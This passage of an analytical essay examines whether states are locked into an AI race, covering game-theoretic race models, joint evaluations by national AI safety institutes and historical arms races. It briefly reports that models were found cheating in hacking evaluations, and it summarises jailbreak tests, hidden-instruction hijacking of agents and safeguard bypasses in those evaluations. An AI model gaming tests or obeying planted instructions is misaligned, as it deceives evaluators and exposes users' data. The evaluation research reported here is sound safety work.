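*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes the shared disaster in its model. Each of two states either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make it safe. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which would do harm C to both states. Pausing removes this risk. C is measured relative to the value of a safe win, so it works much like D. Racing raises a state's chance of winning by an amount that depends on how certain the technology is.

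Their formulas imply that evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty both race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 the game is a stag hunt, and above that pausing is always best. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the boundaries drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty about the technology lowers them further, because a sprint is then less likely to decide who wins.

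The trust problem looks different when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both were equally careful. For C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader then prefers to pause even if the other state races, and the other state races even if the leader pauses. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". In this case, the leader cannot end the race by proving that it has stopped.

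Dung co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent evidence. The moratorium paper also has two authors, out of seven, affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Other researchers have reached similar conclusions, though. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the beliefs behind racing also make it self-defeating, because if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival has a strong motive to attack before it arrives. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, uses the more pessimistic model of the race. But *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, finds that adding cumulative shared risks to the game could create conditions for cooperation. The disagreement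 seems to be mostly about the models' inputs.

### How large is the risk, and do leaders believe in it?

The 15% figure is the weakest input in the moratorium paper. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They acknowledge that median forecasts of extinction itself are often nearer 5%. Respondents were estimating how badly advanced AI might turn out, which isn't the same as how much danger a race adds compared with a pause. Some of that danger would probably remain after a pause, but Roussel and colleagues assume in their model that none would.

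These results depend heavily on how risky racing is. If racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, mutual restraint between evenly matched states would become stable at a C of about 2.9 instead of about 1.6. The worked example is even more sensitive. If its chances of disaster were a third as large, the boundaries would move to 15 and 30, and a D of 12 would put the states in a prisoner's dilemma instead of making restraint the best choice in every case.

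Nobody knows how large D is either. If a disaster means human extinction, many people would put its harm at far more than twelve times the difference between winning and losing. If a leader thinks that living under a rival's domination would be nearly as bad as extinction, D is close to 1 for that leader, and racing looks sensible even at a high risk of disaster. Much of the argument about racing depends on this comparison, which is more a matter of values than of computer science.

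Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and point to open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit, the new safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. The public does seem worried. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, cites a Pew poll from February 2026 in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. But leaders may not share the public's worry. Abiri quotes Biden's successor dismissing AI safeguards as threats to "American technological leadership", and Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to treat superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete experience of it. The incidents that prompted the September call may have started to give them that experience.

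Both governments have to think the danger is high. If an American president put D at 12 and China's leaders put it at 3, the United States would hold back and China would race, by the payoffs in the table. In the stag hunt, each side also has to expect the other to act on its estimate. When leaders think the risk is small, evidence of danger may therefore do more than reassurance. Safety information such as a shared incident report could move a sceptical government from the prisoner's dilemma to the stag hunt, and only then would proof that the rival is complying become useful.

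### The case for racing

Supporters of racing mainly argue that the other side will not stop, and they don't usually deny that AI is dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays have reportedly been influential in Washington, called an international safety treaty "fanciful" and wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". OpenAI warned the US government in 2025 of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", as Abiri notes. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed out that soon after the Future of Life Institute published its call for a prohibition in October 2025, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

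Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out three further arguments for speed. If AGI would cure diseases and make people richer, delay would postpone those benefits. Safety researchers may need the most capable models, both to study and to help with their work, so slowing AI development could also slow safety research. And if AI begins to improve itself quickly, a modest lead could become a decisive one. In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between rivals more stable, while Miles Brundage warns that unbridled competition risks disaster.

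AI's cross-border risks can also be an argument for racing. If a careless system built anywhere could harm everyone, a state that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has a reason to develop the technology first. This argument has some force, but it assumes that the state will stay careful while racing, and the main worry about races is that they make states less careful.

The claim that the other side will not stop is harder to dismiss. In the stag hunt it is a good reason to race, and with D at 8, racing is the better choice for any state that puts the chance of its rival's restraint below one in four. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race no matter what, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. But they note that extinction might be so much worse than a rival's victory that racing would be a mistake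 even then, which corresponds to the case where D is 12.

Their better answer is that a rival's choice can change, since a government that races gives its rival more reason to race too. If Beijing put the chance that Washington would hold back at just over one in four, a few speeches about winning could push that estimate below one in four.

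## What has the exchange of information produced so far?

Most AI agreements promise to share knowledge, which partly shapes a government's guesses about its rival. The published results so far come almost entirely from countries that already trust each other. Most of these results are about how to test AI models, and the rest are mainly shared computing and research money.

### The network's first three joint tests

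AI safety institutes from several countries formed a network in November 2024, and three of them had already tried testing a model together. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran the same public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. In its account of the exercise, *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes mostly discusses why the scores differed. On a set of school maths problems, the American team measured 96.4% correct answers, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%.

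The teams then exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their programs differed in how they extracted the answer from the model's text and in how much text they let the model write. If the limit is too low, a test can cut the model off halfway through its reasoning and mark it wrong. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after the teams debugged the code.

The maths problems were too easy to reveal much about the model, as the institutes acknowledged. But the exercise showed that two competent teams can get scores six percentage points apart because of a detail in the code. They probably wouldn't have found the cause if they had shared only their scores.

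On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the scores differed because the teams made different choices. The American team told the model to reason step by step, spent time improving the instructions, and got 82.7. The British team gave basic instructions with no examples and got 73.3, while Singapore got 77.5. None of these is the true score, because a government worried about weapons wants to know what a model can do when testers work hard to get the best out of it, while a company choosing a chatbot may care more about what it does with little help.

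The second exercise, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Cantonese, Telugu and Kiswahili. Members of the network helped translate more than 6,000 prompts. Some asked for help with crimes or for private information, and others tried to trick the model into dropping its safeguards (jailbreaking). Human raters found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Answers were slightly worse in most languages than in English, and protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of at least one model's answers to jailbreaking prompts were acceptable. On privacy, though, the models did worse in English than in several other languages.

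Testers often use another AI model to mark the answers because human marking is slow. In six of the ten languages, the AI marker disagreed with the human raters on more than 5% of answers, and in Japanese it disagreed on 18.9%. Usually, the tested model had given a warning followed by harmful help, and the AI marker had accepted the answer because of the warning. The human raters also had to decide what counted as harm. The Canadian institute, which rated the Cantonese answers, noted that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test copyright protection, since the poem is out of copyright in Canada. One government would have struggled to find native speakers and local legal knowledge for all ten languages, so cooperation had a fairly clear benefit here.

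The network's third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, meaning AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for help with fraud. In others the request was harmless, but a file contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. One model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%.

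These figures measure more than safety, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't get its tools to work. In English, execution failed on about 30% of the harmless tasks. Lack of skill could also make an agent look safer. The models were sometimes harder to hijack with hidden instructions in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected this was because they were worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

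In the other half of the exercise, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia gave two models 119 hacking puzzles. They varied the prompts, the tools, the randomness of the answers and how long the agent could work. Most of these changes made little difference. Doubling the agent's limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test computers may have mattered more, as a keyword search found signs of them in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and this error caused four of the ten attempts to fail.

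The result about token limits quickly went out of date. Seah and colleagues had warned that it might not hold for more capable models, and in 2026 UK AISI reported that recent models need large token budgets to show what they can do in hacking tests. A testing standard that fixed the 2025 limit would therefore have made newer models look less dangerous than they were. This is a reason for institutes to keep working together after agreeing on a procedure.

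### Later testing and the renamed network

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the Korean and Singaporean institutes would get the same results if they agreed in advance on everything they could think of. Each institute designed six realistic office tasks. In one, an assistant had to email a meeting summary to everyone who attended, including people from another company, without mentioning that its own firm was thinking of suing that company. Both institutes ran all twelve tasks on the same three models, with the same AI marker and marking criteria, but each built its own test software. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent did everything correctly and leaked nothing.

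| Tasks | Model | Singapore's software | Korea's software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore's six | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore's six | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea's six | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea's six | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea's six | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Baek and colleagues stressed how hard it was to reproduce results, but five of the six pairs of results are within five percentage points of each other. Singapore left out 17 runs of the Korean tasks that reached its limit of 60 steps, but counting them as failures would lower its figures by at most about three points. The large gap is for Model B on Singapore's tasks, which it completed correctly less often with the Korean software. Leaks explain almost none of this gap, because Model B handled data safely in 100% of those runs in Singapore and 98.3% in Korea. The two institutes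 would therefore have agreed that Model B was careful with Singapore's tasks but disagreed about how useful it was.

The averages hide some disagreement, though. On Korea's tasks, Model B met the most criteria for correct work in Singapore's runs, while Model A met the most in Korea's, so a ministry choosing between them on that basis would have picked a different model depending on which institute's results it used.

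According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the network's members met in San Diego in December 2025, renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and made Britain its coordinator. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. The new name leaves out the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names. The American institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

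The United States seems to have taken a narrower interest in the network. It helped lead the first joint test but was not among the listed participants in the second or third, although the third used hacking puzzles that the U.S. institute had adapted. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting and said afterwards that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (CAISI, 2026). Government bodies normally do this, but the tone differs from the founding talk of a shared safety mission.

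The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first best-practice guide, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for outside organisations that test models for businesses and governments. Much of its advice follows from the joint exercises. Testers should score all models in the same way, but may need to prompt each one differently to find out the most it can do. They should also record every change they make to the test and compare the AI marker's judgements with those of human raters.

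The guide took the network about twenty months and covers only a small part of the problem. It leaves out agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. These tests arguably matter most for the gravest risks. The network plans to focus on agents next. Tests are also getting harder to trust, since UK AISI reported in the same month that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

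### Testing models before their release

The joint tests described so far used models that companies had already released. Britain and the United States have also tested unreleased models together, which is much closer to what people imagine when governments promise to cooperate on AI safety.

US AISI and UK AISI began by testing an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic. According to their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the two institutes had access for a limited period and gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model in October 2024. They divided the evaluation into biology, hacking, software development and safeguards, but ran separate tests in these areas.

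It helped to have both institutes test the model because they used different challenges. The American institute gave the model 40 public hacking challenges, and it solved 32.5% of them, compared with 35% for the best older model. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and the new model solved 36% of the apprentice-level ones, compared with 29% for the best older model. These gaps are small enough to be partly noise, but private challenges have an advantage because a model may have seen public ones during training. Both institutes also found that they could routinely get past the version of the model's safeguards that they tested.

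The published biology findings came only from the American institute, because the British institute chose not to release its own. The institutes' summary also doesn't mention any changes Anthropic made to the model in response to the tests, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests made it safer.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) did the same with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. The British institute's list of publications, which runs to late October 2026, includes no further joint test of an unreleased model. Each country has continued on its own. The British institute examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. According to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*, CAISI announced agreements with those three companies in 2026 that provide for tests before release, and it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit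 the Trump administration's priorities. The two institutes may still share findings privately. If they don't, companies now go through two sets of tests and neither government benefits from the other's results.

The next joint evaluation on the British list is of a competitor's model, Kimi K3, made by Moonshot AI in Beijing. The two institutes tested it in July 2026, in the days after its release and before the company had made its weights available for download, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated company network, it completed a 32-step attack in one attempt out of ten, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports. The simulated company had no active defenders. In a separate set of 41 tasks, neither Kimi K3 nor another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, achieved a complete break-in,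 while the leading American models achieved 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

This was useful safety information, because anybody can now run Kimi K3 and network owners need to know what it can do. It was also information about a rival's capabilities, which the British institute has begun to measure quite precisely. Earlier in July it estimated that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The governments published these findings, so the Chinese developers learned how far behind they were when everyone else did.

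### Shared computers, money and data

Cooperation on building AI has produced fewer published results than cooperation on testing, although it involves more money. The largest example is probably EuroHPC, through which the EU and other European countries jointly buy and run supercomputers. The number of state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025, and Stanford HAI attributes much of the rise to coordinated programmes such as EuroHPC. Small countries have a reason to share because a machine that would be idle half the time in one country can serve researchers in several.

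But it's hard to say how much of the growth is due to cooperation. North America's total rose almost sevenfold over the same period, to 41, and Stanford HAI links that to a *national* programme for research computing. China has 85. Governments around the world were buying supercomputers, and some of Europe's would have existed without EuroHPC. The count also doesn't reflect the machines' size or what they were used for.

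Joint research funding is much smaller. When the network of institutes started, its members announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images and voices, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*. Canada's institute is also a partner in the Alignment Project, a British-led fund for research into making AI systems do what people intend. By February 2026 the fund had raised £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects. That averages under half a million pounds per project, enough to pay for a few researchers but not to train a large model. It is too early to judge what the projects have found.

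States have jointly made some datasets. The network put the prompts from its language tests on Moonshot, Singapore's open-source testing toolkit (unrelated to the Chinese company), so any government or firm can reuse them. For the test of agents, members produced about 1,200 translated tasks and 1,000 translated software tools, and Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks. These datasets are safety information. The shared dataset most likely to make AI more capable is the Ukrainian battlefield footage that Britain and Denmark are to use, and neither country has yet published a result from it.

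States have also started to build models together. OpenEuroLLM, an EU-backed project to develop open language models for European languages, started in February 2025 with a reported budget of €37.4 million. Leading companies spend far more on a single model, so the project is more likely to help with languages those companies neglect than to catch up with their models.

### Scientists who write papers together

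Much of the exchange between countries happens without any agreement between their governments, because researchers choose to work together. For a long time, the largest exchange was between the two main rivals, the United States and China. Stanford's 2023 AI Index found that their joint AI publications roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021. They had about two and a half times as many as the next pair, Britain and China. But the number grew by only 2.1% from 2020 to 2021, the smallest yearly increase since 2010.

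Those figures end before the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, so they can't show whether the collaboration has since shrunk. Co-authorship also seems a poor measure of what agreements achieve. The United States and China became each other's most frequent partners in AI research without an agreement on AI safety testing, while British and American scientists had worked together for decades before their governments signed one. Nor does a count of papers show whether they contain know-how, safety information or neither.

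### What a proper comparison would need

Nobody has compared states that have an AI agreement with similar states that don't. The published tests and papers are also only the visible part of the exchange. Officials may have warned each other about a dangerous model by telephone, or exchanged nothing for a year, and outsiders could not tell which. Some secrecy is sensible. In a piece for the network, the Canadian institute argued for being as open as possible about how evaluators work while withholding details such as biological weapons questions and new ways to break safeguards.

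The main difficulty in comparing pairs of countries with and without agreements is that countries sign agreements with their friends. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that pairs with an agreement went from 10 joint research projects a year before signing to 16 afterwards, while similar pairs without one went from 10 to 14 over the same years. The agreement would then probably explain only two of the six extra projects. A researcher would need figures from several years before each signing to check that the two groups had been following the same trend.

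The study would also need to measure something closer to safety than the number of meetings or papers. It could count the incidents that one government learned of from another, the faults that developers fixed as a result, and the releases they delayed. To find out whether agreements affect a race, it would have to record how long companies tested their models before release, and whether that time shrank when a government learned that a rival was close. Most of this information is confidential, so the institutes would have to keep consistent records and let an independent researcher read them.

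The network could easily do one part of this now by dividing its next set of tests at random into two halves. The institutes would exchange code and logs before settling on scores for one half, and work alone on the other. If exchange helps, their scores should agree more closely in the first half. The organisers could also plant a few known errors in the tests to check that the teams were finding mistakes and not just copying each other's.

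The wider study would have few cases. It could use Britain's agreements with the United States, Singapore, Canada and Australia to compare the same institute's dealings with each partner before and after signing, but four agreements are far too few for reliable statistics. A detailed history of each would probably be more informative.

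## Does knowing how far a rival has got make a race safer or more dangerous?

The British AI Security Institute has published an estimate of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking. Developers on both sides of the gap could read it, and it is hard to say whether that was good. Researchers have mostly studied this question with game theory, and their best-known result is that a race can be safest when nobody knows how anybody is doing.

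### A race in which haste can beat ability

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

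A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 2, a team of capability 2 that takes full precautions scores 1, the same as a team of capability 1 that takes none. If μ is 0.1, all the teams are about equally capable, and the team that takes the fewest precautions wins.

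How much safety the teams choose in a Nash equilibrium depends on what they know. The reasoning is easiest to follow with two teams.

In the first case, neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both choose the same s, and one considers cutting it by a tiny amount ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, the chance that its rival was ahead by less than ε. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains seε/μ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now ε more likely to fail, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(2e), or μ/(en) with n teams. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions.

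Now suppose each team knows its own capability x but not its rival's. Stronger teams can take more precautions and still win, so suppose each team's safety level is s = kx for some constant k. A team wins when its rival is weaker, which happens with probability x/μ, so if it cuts safety by ε, the lost safety lowers its expected payoff by εx/μ. The gain from the cut is larger than before because stronger teams also take more precautions, which makes the scores closer together than the capabilities. The cut lets the team beat a rival whose capability is up to ε/(1 − k) above its own, so it gains seε/((1 − k)μ). Setting this equal to the loss gives k = 1/(1 + e), so the team chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e). With n teams, the level is x/(en − e + 1).

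Finally, suppose everyone knows everything and the stronger team leads by Δ. To overtake, the weaker team must cut its safety below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety, so it can expect a payoff of at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It therefore won't try to overtake as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader chooses Δ/e, the highest level of safety that gives its rival no reason to overtake.

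The disaster risk is the average of 1 − s over all the winners that chance could produce.

| What the two teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Disaster risk | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No capabilities | μ/(2e) | 1 − μ/(2e), or 0 if μ is at least 2e | 0% | 0% |
| Their own (private) | x/(1 + e) | 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + e)), or (1 + e)²/(3μ²) if μ is at least 1 + e | 33% | 56% |
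| Both (public) | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(3e), or e/μ − e²/(3μ²) if μ is at least e | 42% | 42% |

The race is safest when neither team knows how far either has got, because a team that doesn't know it is weak has no reason to take extra risks. Once it knows, it expects to lose, so it sees little value in precautions that only matter if it wins. If both teams are weak, the winner will then be one that took few precautions. The zeros in the table don't hold for all values of e and μ. When both are 1, the risk is 50% even if neither team knows how far either has got, and 67% in the other two cases.

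In 2011 Bostrom wrote about "information hazards", harms that come from people learning something true, and Armstrong and colleagues present their result as an example. But an agreement between governments can only take two states from knowing their own progress to also knowing each other's. It can't make them forget what their own engineers have told them. In the model, whether sharing that information makes the race safer or more dangerous depends on the numbers.

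### Why openness helps in one race and hurts in another

Making capabilities public raises the risk from 33% to 42% when e = 1 and μ = 2, but lowers it from 56% to 42% when e = 0.5 and μ = 1.

The public risk is the same in both races because it depends only on the ratio of enmity (e) to μ. Halving μ halves the typical lead, from 0.67 to 0.33. But halving enmity also makes the follower half as keen to overtake, so the leader can be as safe as before with the smaller lead.

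When teams can't see each other's capability, the risk depends on the ratio of 1 + e to μ instead. If e and μ are both halved, the typical winner's capability halves from 1.33 to 0.67, but 1 + e falls only from 2 to 1.5, so the average winner's safety drops from 67% to 44%. Lower enmity therefore reduces risk much less than it does when teams can see each other's capability.

The private formula gives a strange result when the teams hardly care who wins. With e = 0.01 and μ = 1, the public risk is 1% and the private risk is 34%. The teams still cut corners because their scores are so close that a team taking slightly more care would lose to weaker, more reckless ones. This probably points to a flaw in the assumption that the highest score always wins, however small the margin.

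As ability comes to matter more (as μ rises), private information becomes safer than public information. Under private information, a reckless team can win only if both teams are weak, and the chance of that falls as 1/μ². Under public information, the teams only need to be close in ability, and the chance of that falls as 1/μ. With e = 0.5, raising μ from 1 to 4 cuts the risk from 56% to 5% under private information and from 42% to 12% under public information.

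The number of teams also affects the risk. With e = 1 and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0% to 60% when nobody knows any capability, and to 67% in the other two cases. The one exception is that extra teams make the race slightly safer when ability matters a great deal and information is private, because they are less likely to all be weak. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk with private information is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

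Armstrong and colleagues cautiously suggested that teams might share more when enmity and μ are low and guard their knowledge otherwise, but added that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

### What luck changes

Real technology races involve luck, so a weaker laboratory sometimes finds the right idea first. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the 2013 model but has two states instead of n teams and lets the state with the lower score sometimes win. A state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is called decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20. In the limit of infinite m, the leader always wins, as in the 2013 model.

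At the example values e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and riskier when m is above that. Near m = 0, the race is safe with either public or private information, because a state gains almost nothing by cutting corners.

The switch happens because luck increases caution most among states that know they are level. In the 2013 model, two such states take no precautions at all, since even a tiny cut in safety would decide the race. With luck, the same cut improves a state's odds only slightly. Two exactly level states each choose a safety level of 2/(em), where e is the enmity between them and m is lower when luck matters more. With e = 0.9, that is 11% when m is 20, 37% when m is 6 and full safety when m is about 2. A state that can't see its rival's capability is already unsure how much a cut in safety would improve its odds,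 so adding luck changes its behaviour less.

At least for these values, the extra danger from openness above m = 6 must shrink to nearly nothing as decisiveness becomes extreme. When luck plays no part, the 2013 formulas give a risk of 49.5% for both private and public information, because the example lies almost exactly on the point where the two risks cross. Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that the risk with public information declines mildly once m is above 20. The information hazard in their example is therefore limited to fairly decisive races in which luck still plays some part.

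They also give a general condition for public information to be riskier when luck plays no part, but it seems to contain a misprint. Their inequality reads μ > ((1 + e)³ + e²)/(3e). Setting the public formula in the table above greater than the private one gives:

e/μ − e²/(3μ²) > (1 + e)²/(3μ²), so μ > ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e).

This inequality has a square where the published version has a cube, and it holds for μ of at least 1 + e. With e = 0.5, openness becomes the riskier choice when μ exceeds 1.67, rather than 2.42 as in the published version. At μ = 2, the risk is 23% with public information and 19% with private information, whereas the published inequality implies that openness is safer.

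Emery-Xu and colleagues make another change that probably matters more for AI. In the 2013 model only the winner can cause a disaster, but a company that comes second in AI usually releases its model anyway. When the loser's carelessness counts too, the race becomes more dangerous in every case they study, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions and so takes fewer. With e = 1, μ = 2, no luck and no knowledge of capabilities, the risk rises from 0% to 50% if winner and loser contribute equally to safety.

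Whether openness would help in AI depends on how decisive the race is, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is low when a field is new and researchers don't know which approach will work, and high when progress means improving something that already exists. In 2023 they warned governments against believing hype about rapid and certain progress, partly because experts then thought human-level AI was decades away. That forecast now looks wrong. If governments now believe that a modest lead in chips or automated research will decide the race, publishing evidence that rivals are close is more likely to be dangerous.

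Decisiveness in these models also concerns who wins one big prize. If a state lost very little by finishing six months behind, enmity would be low, and a report that the race was close would do little harm.

### The historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with four cases, chosen to fit the combinations of private or public information with a large or small gap between the leader and the laggard. The cases don't all support the argument equally well. The dates and figures given here are from their paper.

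| Case | Information and gap, as they classify it | Risk they expect | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US–Soviet missile race | Private, large | High | Most American missiles came after the truth was known |
| Space Race | Public, small | High | A failed satellite launch threatens few people |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Public, large | Low | The treaty also offers rewards and threatens punishment |
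| South Africa's nuclear programme | Private, small | Low | South Africa was not close to any leader |

The missile race between the United States and the Soviet Union is an example of how secrecy can do harm. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when it learned that the estimate was wrong, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

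By 1965 the Americans had more than 1,000 missiles, at least 96% of which arrived after they learned that their fear was mistaken. If that fear had driven the build-up, it should have slowed at that point. Some of the missiles were presumably already on order, and a government may find it hard to cancel a programme that employs thousands of people. But ignorance explains the start of the build-up much better than its size.

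The case also fits the model awkwardly. The Americans thought they were far behind, and in the public version of the model a state that knows it is far behind stops competing. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead use the private version, where a state that thinks it is weak gambles. But states cannot lie about their capability in either version, and the lie was what mattered in 1957. The contest was also partly about producing more of an existing weapon, which Emery-Xu and colleagues elsewhere distinguish from a race to invent a new one.

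The Space Race fits the model better. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in the same month as Khrushchev's boast. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority, but he sped it up after Sputnik. One launch failed in December, and another succeeded in January 1958. Public proof that the rival was slightly ahead seems to have made the United States hurry. But Sputnik also humiliated the United States, so it may have raised the value of winning as well as showing who was ahead. The model is also about disasters that harm everyone, while a rocket that explodes on its pad mostly harms the country that built it.

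The Non-Proliferation Treaty is weak evidence for the claim that states compete less when they know they are far behind. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but chose not to race against countries whose lead was obvious. They also had other reasons not to, because the treaty gives its members access to peaceful nuclear technology and a secret weapons programme risks strong retaliation. Either reason could persuade a state not to build a bomb, even if it had no idea how many warheads the great powers owned. South Africa built a bomb despite knowing about the same lead.

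South Africa began its nuclear programme in 1971, assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990, before dismantling them all. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that secrecy kept its neighbours from racing, because they didn't know how far behind they were. This is plausible, but South Africa was far behind the superpowers, and nobody was competing with it to finish first. The secret was also incomplete, since the United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to it. At most, the case suggests that hiding a weapon can avoid provoking others, whereas the model's claim is about two close rivals.

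The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bomb, is their example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the uncertainty had fallen enough for the United States to forecast when the bombs would be ready, and it spent heavily to build them quickly. The physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues' calculations showed this was improbable, though some colleagues remained uneasy until after the first test.

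Albert Einstein later said that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that information about a rival can prevent a race from starting. But Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite Daniel Ellsberg, the former nuclear war planner, who noted that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. As with the missiles, good news about the rival came too late to slow a project that was already moving fast.

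The history gives moderate support to the idea that rivals hurry when they are close and can see each other's progress. It gives less support to the idea that accurate information calms them, mainly because governments tended to get that information after they had committed themselves.

### What changes when rivals can respond

Both models set what each team knows before the game begins, so no state can choose to publish, hide or exaggerate its results, or steal its rival's. Real states do all of these, and Emery-Xu and colleagues mention that Soviet spying probably brought forward the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. The choice to disclose is also informative, because rivals will tend to wonder why a government that could share its results has stayed silent.

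The models also leave out agreements, which matters most where they predict the most danger. If capabilities are public, e is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. The expected payoffs are 0.2 for the leader and 0.1 for the follower. If both could commit to full precautions, the leader would win safely and the payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5. Knowing each other's capabilities makes this bargain easy to identify, but the two sides cannot make it in these models because each chooses once and cannot react to the other.

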